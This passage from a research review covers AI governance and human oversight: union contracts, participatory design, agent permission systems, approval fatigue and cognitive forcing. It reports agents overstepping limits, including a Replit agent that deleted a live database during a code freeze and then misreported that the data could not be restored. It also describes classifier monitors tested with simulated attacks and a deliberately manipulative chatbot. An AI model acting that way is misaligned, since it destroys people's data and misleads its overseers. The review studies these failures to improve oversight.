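The contract that ended the strike largely met the first two. According to the WGA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, AI-generated text does not count as literary material under the contract, and a company must tell writers if anything it gives them was generated by AI. The company cannot require a writer to use a tool such as ChatGPT, but a writer may choose to use one if the company agrees.

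Much of the protection comes from rules on pay and credit. If a studio hands a writer an AI-generated screenplay, it has to treat that person as the first writer and cannot pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. The studio can still use AI to generate a draft, but it saves much less money that way.

The guild obtained only an acknowledgement that it could still argue that training AI on writers' work was prohibited. The renewed contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, goes slightly further. According to the WGA's summary, companies must notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative system. The guild may then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but cannot block it. Members approved the whole contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026), but the vote is weak evidence of their opinion of the AI terms because the negotiations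 had centred on rescuing the union's health fund.

The contract gives writers more say over some decisions than others. The guild negotiates the terms with the studios, and each writer can refuse to use AI, but when a studio sells training rights, the guild is entitled only to be notified and to discuss the sale. Arbitrators hear claims under the contract, which makes it much harder to ignore than a public consultation. However, it binds only the companies that signed it. When the guild objected in December 2024 to AI developers using scripts without permission, it wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies, asking them to stop the practice.

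### Democracy-in-the-loop

Unions and works councils negotiate the terms on which an organisation uses a system. In *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) propose "democracy-in-the-loop", in which groups of citizens question and adjust a system while using it. They argue that the conventional human-in-the-loop approach makes one operator stand in for society and rarely gives that person the power to challenge the system's assumptions.

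The idea was tried in four workshops in late 2024. The Brussels workshop had about 30 people, mostly from policymaking bodies and civil society. The others had 12 adults recruited through a non-profit organisation in Madrid, 16 economics students in Kraków, and 12 people from technology and design in Dublin. Each group discussed how the EU could support a fair transition for workers as AI spreads.

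The participants used a chatbot, built on GPT-4, that the organisers had deliberately made less convenient:

- The group had to agree on each question before a facilitator typed it in.
- The chatbot drew on 30 listed sources, which participants could select or leave out.
- A 30-question quiz assigned each person one of eight political profiles, such as "worker advocate", and showed how the profile affected the chatbot's answers.
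- The answers came as dry, one-page policy briefs for the group to criticise.

Because participants had to agree on a question, they discussed what they wanted to know and the assumptions in their wording. Many found the profiles crude and polarising. In Kraków, people distrusted government sources, while in Madrid they were more wary of the news media. Groups in both cities asked questions about local problems that the chatbot could not answer. Ohren and colleagues conclude that the obstacles made people more curious and critical, though they also report that some unplanned faults were merely frustrating.

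The evidence from the workshops is thin, consisting of field notes and interviews with the facilitators. No group used an ordinary chatbot for comparison, and skilled facilitators might have produced an equally critical discussion without any AI. Participants could choose among sources but could not redesign the tool, and no public body had to act on their conclusions. The workshops are therefore better evidence that people can examine an AI system together than that they can govern one.

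### Whether a system could set its own limits

In OpenAI's exercise, a language model drafted some of the proposed rules, which raises the question of why people should set the limits at all. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) argues that they have to. It imagines an AI system made of competing modules, which lose computing resources when they behave harmfully. People have three jobs that they cannot delegate to the system: deciding which modules exist and where the boundaries between them lie, setting the initial rules of competition, and watching for drift. Chai's main argument, which concerns the first job, is that learning takes place inside a structure, so the system cannot learn the structure itself, just as nobody learns how many players a game has by playing it.

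This is unconvincing as a claim about what machines can do. Engineers have used automated search for years to choose the structure of neural networks, and Chai accepts that a system can partly learn the rules of competition from experience. Somebody still has to tell the search what it may vary and what counts as success, so the process needs a starting point from outside. But it doesn't follow that people have to choose each module or stay involved afterwards.

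The case for human control is stronger if it rests on people's authority to set limits instead of their ability to set them well. Even if a model could draft better rules than a committee, the people living under those rules would still have reason to want the power to reject them. Choosing limits also means choosing between values, such as a user's freedom and the safety of others. OpenAI's 2026 account of the Model Spec argues that intelligence alone cannot settle such trade-offs, and that telling a model only to be "helpful and safe" would leave people no way to debate what it should refuse. Enforcement in software matters too, because a limit does little to restrain a system that can rewrite it.

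Delegating only the drafting to a model also carries a risk. In OpenAI's exercise, a researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. Reviewers who see only a model's list of proposals may not notice what it left out. But the automated method can handle far more responses than researchers can, so it might be sensible to use both and let people add proposals as well as remove them.

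Chai's argument also does not settle who should decide, so a company could accept all of it and still leave every decision to its own engineers. Chai concedes that designers have their own biases and interests, and that the framework cannot determine which values they should build in.

### Objections to wider participation

One objection is that the participants do not represent the people affected. Participants in OpenAI's study, for example, had to be able to read English. Cohen and Suzor add that the public affected by a general-purpose model keeps changing as people find new uses for it, and that a majority may overlook a harm that falls on a minority. Random selection does not remove the problem. Ohren and colleagues cite the Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly on climate change, where a selection algorithm left out people from Pacific island states, which are among the places climate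 change affects most.

Organisers can recruit people from the groups most at risk, and elected bodies such as works councils at least have a mandate from their voters. The staff of a few AI companies, who would otherwise decide, are not representative either.

Participation also takes time and money. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that full participation would mean people coming to the office to make every decision and having no life of their own. But the public doesn't need to make every decision; it could concentrate on a few, such as a system's purpose, its forbidden uses and the conditions for withdrawing it. Elected representatives can take on much of the work. Elmqvist and colleagues report that having influence over new technology made workers in the Scandinavian projects less resistant to it. Another project saved time by having participants train models to vote on their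 behalf, though they then had one more automated system to check.

The most serious objection to participation is that organisations use it as cover. Arnstein warned that consultation lets those in power say they have considered every side while changing nothing. Some researchers told Delgado and colleagues that even a little participation is better than none. That is plausible if the organiser is open about how little it is offering, but much less so if a company cites a two-hour workshop as a reason not to give people stronger rights. Companies can address some of this suspicion by publishing the proposals they reject, with reasons, so that outsiders can see whether the public ever changed a decision the company cared about.

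### Challenging decisions from outside

Cohen and Suzor propose making it easier for the public to challenge companies outside the forums that the companies run. They call this public contestability and set out three conditions for it. People must be able to organise, because existing complaint procedures mostly serve individuals. Power must be divided among people who can check one another and whom a company cannot easily dismiss. And the public needs information from independent sources, such as outside audits.

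They cite robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare debts, as an example of how much pressure this can take. Its errors and illegality came to light through individual complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage, class actions and several official inquiries. Formal power can also fail without support. In 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which existed to protect the company's public mission, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned after staff and investors objected, and most of the board resigned.

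Important decisions about advanced AI still involve few outsiders. CBS News reported that President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards in September 2026. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that no legislature or public vote had any part in this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a body to coordinate safety testing and incident reports, modelled on the American securities industry's self-regulator. Austin points out that nobody would supervise the new body, whereas a government agency supervises the securities regulator. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

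*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, makes a similar point about military uses. It credits Anthropic with resisting the American government more forcefully than any other major AI company had, but argues that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide whether AI may identify bombing targets. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) warns that U.S. legislators who try to write a model's principles themselves may come into conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

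*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. That independence would answer the charge that companies control the agenda, but it would leave the assembly with no obvious way to enforce its decisions, because it is governments that can make companies obey.

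## Limits on what an AI agent may do without approval

Once people have chosen limits for a system, software has to apply them to individual actions. This is especially difficult with AI agents because a user gives the agent a goal and the agent chooses the steps, such as running code or sending messages. Nobody can therefore list in advance everything it will do.

### How one action passes through a permission system

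Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

A permission system would check that command against a set of rules before it ran. The rules might allow the agent to read files, forbid it to send passwords to an outside address, and require approval before it deletes shared work. The deletion therefore waits for the user's approval. The user sees that colleagues would lose their branches and refuses. The system logs the proposed command, the rule that applied and the refusal, and the agent then deletes only the local copies.

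Action gating means holding a consequential action until a person explicitly approves it. Mitchell and colleagues add that the approval prompt can offer options besides yes or no, such as deleting only the local branches. They call the full set of such boundaries for an agent "bounded autonomy".

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents. Of these, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

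### The deletion of a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a Replit coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing was supposed to change, and according to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

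The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and no software enforced it. The app also used a single database for both testing and live data, so an agent running tests could destroy live data. The app needed a block on the agent's access to live data. An approval prompt might have helped, but an agent building an app has little reason to be able to delete customer records.

Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one. According to its current documentation, the agent can edit only the development database. When a user publishes a new version of an app, changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one. The system flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that the new measures would enforce a code freeze.

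A startup called PocketOS had a similar accident in April 2026. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that one call to its hosting company's software erased the live database and the backups, which were on the same storage volume. The software did not ask for confirmation. The data would have been recoverable if the backups had been stored elsewhere, so a rule about "irreversible" actions has to account for how an organisation stores its data as well as what the command does.

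### Approval fatigue

Requiring approval for every action could prevent some of these accidents, but people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

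Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky) replaces the user's check. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so its *c*, as defined earlier for reviewers, was 0.89, compared with 0.136 for the testers. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding them to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught by about half a percentage point.

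The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so an engineer protecting a company's live systems would probably do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when it made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Even so, the fall within sessions is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to do so than those who did not (70% compared with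 43%). These are self-reports from a sample that was not representative, but they give little support to the idea that warning people about the risks will make them read the approval prompts.

Some approval prompts also give users too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so reading the prompt more closely would not have helped. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

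### How autonomy grows with experience

People let an agent do more without approval as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

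That is plausible, and it may be a better use of a programmer's attention. But users interrupted most often to give missing technical context or corrections, rather than to prevent damage. Wu and colleagues similarly found that 65% of developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting also takes time, and according to TechSpot the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

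*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because users may approve out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. A company that widened an agent's permissions because users kept clicking "approve" could be responding to their fatigue.

### How to spend 33 minutes of review

Suppose an agent requests 200 approvals a day and its user spends 10 seconds on each, or about 33 minutes in total. If only ten irreversible actions required approval, the user could examine each for three minutes and finish in 30.

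Which choice prevents more harm depends on where the harm is. Let *s* be the share of the day's expected harm that comes from the ten irreversible actions, counting both how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be. If quick review catches a share *q* of the harm, and thorough review catches a share *t* of the harm it covers, then thorough review is better when

*s* × *t* > *q*, or *s* > *q*/*t*

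Anthropic's experiment suggests a *q* of about 0.136. It did not test three-minute reviews, but if they catch half of the harm, the ten actions have to account for more than 27% of the expected harm. If quick review instead catches 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for the remaining 150, it averages 8%, and the threshold falls to 16%.

The ten actions are only 5% of the total, but they could easily pass either threshold. A bad edit may take a few minutes to undo, while a company that loses its customer records may never get them back. The longer review is therefore probably the better use of the time, provided that three minutes improve the user's judgement. A user who can't tell what a command will do gains little from looking at it for longer.

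The choice also depends on identifying the right ten actions. Reading a file changes nothing, for example, but if the file contains a password that then leaks, nobody can make it secret again. The other 190 actions still need some protection, such as backups and automatic checks.

Ten may be a high estimate. When Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, or one or two in every 200. An AI model classified the actions with limited knowledge of the systems involved, so the true share could be higher. If it is close to 0.8%, the user would also have time to check a random sample of the reversible actions.

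### Rules based on consequences

Whether an action needs approval can depend on whether it can be undone, how much money it spends, what data it touches and whom it affects. Rules like these are easier to understand than rules about particular software tools, because it is often hard to tell from a tool's name what it does.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether ordinary users could set such rules for themselves. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, including reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

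One group approved or refused every action. A second group ruled on only the ten actions an AI model passed on to them, including all seven unauthorised ones. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The people who set rules stopped the fewest unauthorised actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything and 54% in the group assisted by a model. The difference between the people who set rules and the model-assisted group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Those who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They then approved 67% of the unauthorised actions they saw, while the group that decided everything approved 40%.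 The reason is unclear, but they may have taken a prompt as a sign that their protection was working, and relaxed.

The study was short and no real money was at stake. Yan also recruited some later participants only for the group that set rules, which weakens the comparison. But the results show that "ask" postpones a decision to a moment when the user may be less careful. The "never" rules stopped 31 unauthorised actions without needing anyone's attention.

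Software must also match each tool to its consequences, which is difficult. In a separate test, Yan used a language model for this matching and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The model let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Removing an agent's access to a database, as Replit did, avoids this source of error.

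No list of permissions fully captures what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can stay within every permission boundary and still do more than the task called for. It suggests that approval prompts should tell users whether an action can be undone, to help them decide which requests to examine more closely.

### Batches, automatic checks and separate approvers

An agent can interrupt the user less often by completing a logical unit of work, such as one new feature, before the user reviews all of its changes together. This suits edits to files whose earlier versions remain available, which is why auto mode lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a check. It does not suit payments or emails, which take effect before anyone sees the batch. Batches can also grow too large to review. More than half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues had difficulty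 reviewing large changes or changes across several files.

Automatic pre-checks reduce the number of decisions people have to make. A simple check might confirm that a payment is under a set amount. Auto mode's classifier has the harder task of judging whether the user authorised a risky action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence it. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

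In tests before the larger experiment, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent. A request to "clean up" some proposed changes, for instance, does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite their history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

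Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating roles so that the person overseeing an agent does not benefit when its output is approved. A programmer with a deadline saves time by approving the agent's work quickly, so a company might require a colleague to approve changes to its live systems. The colleague would also need enough time and knowledge to refuse.

The same concern applies to whoever builds the automatic check. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep blocks rare. Outside testing can partly offset this. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with simulated attacks, some of which it never showed to Anthropic. After Anthropic made improvements, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

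### Limits that change with the stage of work

An agent may need less freedom at one stage of a project than at another. *Beyond One User and One Model* (Wang and Kuang, 2026) proposes adjustable limits for teams that use language models to analyse interviews. A senior researcher might keep the model out of the first reading so that junior colleagues engage with the interviews themselves. The researcher might then bring it in later, when the team has a large set of themes to manage. The proposal draws on Kuang's earlier experiments on software usability, in which unprompted AI suggestions encouraged confirmation bias, but suggestions were useful after people had done their own analysis.

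Developers already vary an agent's autonomy by activity, but only a little. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% gave agents high autonomy in testing and 34% in planning. Differences between developers explained far more of the variation in autonomy (27.6%) than differences between activities (2.1%). A company that wants its limits to depend on the activity will probably have to set them centrally, because individual developers seem to follow their own habits.

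### Cognitive Core

Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, combines several of these ideas in Cognitive Core, a system for decisions such as appeals against a health insurer's refusal to authorise treatment. The system divides its work into nine types of step, which include retrieving evidence, checking it against rules, recommending a decision and challenging that recommendation. Another step then assigns the case to one of four tiers:

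| Tier | What happens to the decision |
|---|---|
| Auto | It takes effect without review |
| Spot check | It takes effect, and reviewers look at a sample of about 10% |
| Gate | It waits until a reviewer with the right authority approves it |
| Hold | It waits under the strictest tier, used for example when a case file contains an attempt to force approval |

The choice of tier rests on several measures rather than on the model's overall confidence in its answer. For example, the software calculates the share of requested sources that returned data and the share of applicable rules that the system checked. It combines these with the model's ratings of its own reasoning, which have a weight of 40%. A language model reads the results and chooses the tier. It can raise a case above the default tier but cannot lower it, and the choice is then fixed.

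If the case has to wait, the software tracks it through steps that include assignment to a reviewer, review, and approval or rejection. It blocks any step taken out of order, so the agent cannot carry out the decision while the case is still waiting for a reviewer. It also logs each step in a record designed to reveal tampering.

Seck compared Cognitive Core with two standard ways of prompting a language model on 11 insurance appeals, giving all three the same documents. The paper reports that Cognitive Core decided ten cases correctly (91%), but the paper's case-by-case results show two errors, which leaves nine correct (82%). Those results also show five and four correct decisions for the other methods, one fewer each than the paper states, so Cognitive Core's lead is about the same either way.

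Seck puts more weight on "silent errors", wrong decisions that take effect without any signal for human review. Cognitive Core made none, because both of its wrong decisions went to the gate tier. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because seven of the 11 cases had to wait for a person, and a random choice of seven would have included both errors 38% of the time. The other two methods had no review tiers, so all their errors counted as silent.

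The test also did not include human reviewers, so it cannot show whether they would have corrected the two decisions. In one of them, Cognitive Core first recommended approving part of the treatment, which was correct, but switched to approving all of it after its own challenge step found fault with the first answer. The second answer also failed a challenge, so a reviewer who saw both failures would at least have known what to check.

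Seck acknowledges that 11 cases from one field are too few to establish the system's accuracy. He says he chose them to expose the kinds of failure the design is meant to prevent. A larger trial would need to measure the burden on reviewers. If an insurer held seven of every 11 appeals for approval, its staff would face a long queue and might start approving cases as automatically as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. The share of cases held should be lower in ordinary work, where more cases are routine, but nobody has reported what it would be.

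## Making a person think before accepting an AI recommendation

A person who reviews fewer decisions has more time for each one, but may still accept the AI's answer after a glance. Some designers therefore try to make people think before they can accept a recommendation. This approach, called cognitive forcing, comes from medicine, where hospitals have doctors use checklists, take a "time-out" before settling on a diagnosis, or rule out an alternative.

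Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice and reduced overreliance, meaning people followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions. Later trials have had much less consistent results.

### Fast thinking and anchoring

Buçinca and colleagues start from dual-process theory, which holds that people think either fast, using habits and rules of thumb, or slowly, by working through the evidence. People mostly think fast because it takes little effort and usually gives good answers, and experts depend on it too. Someone who has used a reliable AI system for a while may learn the rule of thumb that it is usually right, and then accept each new recommendation without examining the case.

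Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often take an AI's explanation as a general sign that the system is competent, which can make them trust a wrong answer more. Developers hoped that people who saw the AI's reasons could spot a bad one, but checking an explanation takes effort.

Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. A doctor who reads "fracture" before looking at an X-ray may search for one and pay less attention to the rest of the image. Researchers observed a similar effect among nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who judged skin conditions with an AI tool. People deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's university department. Even physicians did so, particularly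 when the suggestion came with a written explanation.

People can defer more without making more mistakes. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, though medical students were more deferential to it. For laypeople, explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If those are percentage points, explanations improve laypeople's overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time.

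### How the designs work

Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool to help check X-rays for fractures. In an answer-first design, she examines the image and records "no fracture" before the software shows her the AI's answer. She moves on if the two answers match. If they differ, she has a reason to look again, and can then keep or change hers.

A simpler method is to delay the AI's answer by, say, 30 seconds, in the hope that the doctor will form her own view while she waits. Nothing requires her to, and over 100 X-rays the waiting adds up to 50 minutes.

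The software can also hide the AI's answer until the doctor asks for it. People sometimes resist advice they did not request, and they may consider advice more carefully when they have chosen to see it. This design saves time on easy cases, but a doctor who is confident and wrong may never ask for the answer.

Another option is to show the recommendation but require the doctor to answer a question, such as what assumptions the recommendation depends on or why it might be wrong, before she can click "accept". To answer, she has to look for a weakness in the recommendation.

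A cue, such as a red light beside a doubtful recommendation, points the doctor to the cases that most need her attention. It takes almost none of her time and does not force her to do anything. Its value depends on its accuracy, because a green light beside a wrong answer could make her less careful than she would be with no light.

### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues analysed results from 199 people recruited online. Each person saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others used one of three forcing designs: answering first, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button to see the suggestion.

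| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Together they more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on the same questions.

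Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, a gain of 19 points on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67% when the AI was right. People corrected more of the AI's errors but also replaced more of its correct answers with wrong ones. A forcing design may therefore be worth using mainly where following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

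Buçinca and colleagues also reported that people liked the most effective designs least. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less keen to use them often, but that difference could be due to chance. Most of the evidence for the trade-off is correlational. People who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. This might be because demanding designs are both unpleasant and effective, or because people who trust an AI check it less, whatever the design.

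The experiment also raised a concern about fairness. Some people enjoy effortful thinking more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, which included the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But on the easier task of choosing what to remove, both groups improved by about 20 percentage points.

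### Questions about an AI's plan

AI systems now often present a plan and a long draft, which take more work to check than a single answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft Research, tested whether questions about the plan would help people check the output. Their 214 participants reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up council minutes. The researchers put a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps into three of the plans, and carried each error through into the draft.

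One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption the AI had made. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and gave written feedback.

The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed outputs and the what-if group accepted the most, and the difference between them was statistically significant. Neither group differed reliably from the control group. The paper concludes that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, but the comparison with the control group is the one that matters to a company deciding whether to add the question.

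The trial's adjusted results contradict its raw results. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback, although its raw accuracy was the highest. After adjustment, tasks with errors also appeared easier to judge than tasks without, the opposite of the raw results. One possible explanation is that the analysis modelled the odds of inaccurate feedback and the paper reported them as the odds of accurate feedback. If so, the adjusted result would support the assumptions question. Until somebody resolves the contradiction, this trial is weak evidence for or against the question.

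Participants' opinions of the exercise again didn't match their performance. Those who had answered both questions rated it most helpful, but they did not do reliably better than the control group. In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions led some to go back to plan steps and source documents they had skipped. One participant complained that the what-if question interrupted their train of thought.

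### Answering first and then changing a right answer

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the answer-first design on an AI that was breaking down. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing each recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

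The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, it was right 90% of the time in the first ten cases, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten, and never in the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who had answered first were right 52% of the time, while those who had seen the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. The 12.5-point gap between these two groups of 24 has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the trial does not establish that answering first is harmful. But it is evidence against the idea that answering first reliably protects people from a failing system.

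The physicians who answered first stayed about as accurate in their initial classifications of heart sounds throughout, but they then abandoned some of the correct ones. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so every switch to its answer there replaced a correct classification with an incorrect one.

A little probability shows why they might have switched. Let *h* be the physician's accuracy alone and *a* the AI's accuracy, and suppose that they make their mistakes independently. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The chance that it is the AI is

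*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

When a physician who is right 75% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, the chance that the AI is right is 89%. A physician who believed the advertised 96% would reasonably switch to the AI's answer. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the chance is only 25%, and the physician should keep the original answer. Recording an answer first reveals the disagreement, but people need to know the AI's current accuracy to decide whether to switch.

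The researchers did not tell the physicians which answers were right. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed. Physicians in the answer-first group also became less confident in their initial answers, even though those answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that some wrongly doubted themselves instead of the AI.

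Real systems rarely go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a doctor would normally have a patient to examine. But some failures would be harder to notice because they develop slowly or affect only some patients. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers can detect these failures better than busy physicians because they can monitor results across many cases.

### Cues and warnings

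A more successful trial gave physicians information about each recommendation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, asked 72 physicians to work through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious, deliberate errors. All the physicians had training in using AI, and they needed at least ten hours of it to take part, according to the registration details reproduced on ClinicalTrialsFinder under the same title.

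Half of the participants also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher on an expert marking scheme, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The true benefit could be small or nearly twice the estimate.

The ratings averaged the judgements of three other language models, so these physicians had a second opinion that the control group lacked. They may have thought harder about the cases with a red light, or they may just have trusted the other models. Either could help a patient, but only harder thinking would show that the cue worked as intended. To separate the two effects, researchers could give one group the ratings and ask another to look for errors without them. The cue may also fail when all three models share ChatGPT's error, because a physician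 could then see a green light beside a dangerous recommendation.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) compared a warning with one that people had to answer. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to manipulate them, for instance by promoting a particular brand. In some groups, a cartoon dog warned participants when it detected manipulation. The warning alone reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the share was 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other two figures.

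The experiment gives no reason to add a written reply, though with 30 people in each group it could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The plain warning worked without making people any better at identifying manipulation. Across the groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge someone with bad motives could use the same kind of warning to steer people, so they want independent auditors to examine the warning system as well as the chatbot.

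### When people cannot see the error

Forcing designs can't help much if the person has no way to recognise a mistake. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which 373 people received biased AI advice while making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. Three forcing designs did not reduce the effect of the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

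Bias may be especially hard to catch by thinking about one case. A recommendation to call the police can look reasonable for a particular patient, even if the system makes it more often for Black patients than for white patients in the same condition. The pattern appears only when somebody compares many cases.

Changing the form of the AI's advice may work better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. They showed no bias without AI advice. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of recommending an action, their decisions remained unbiased.

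Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts. They relied less on wrong suggestions when the software explained part of the solution, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that showing the complete solution worked better. A complete path is easy to check, so leaving out half of it may give people more work.

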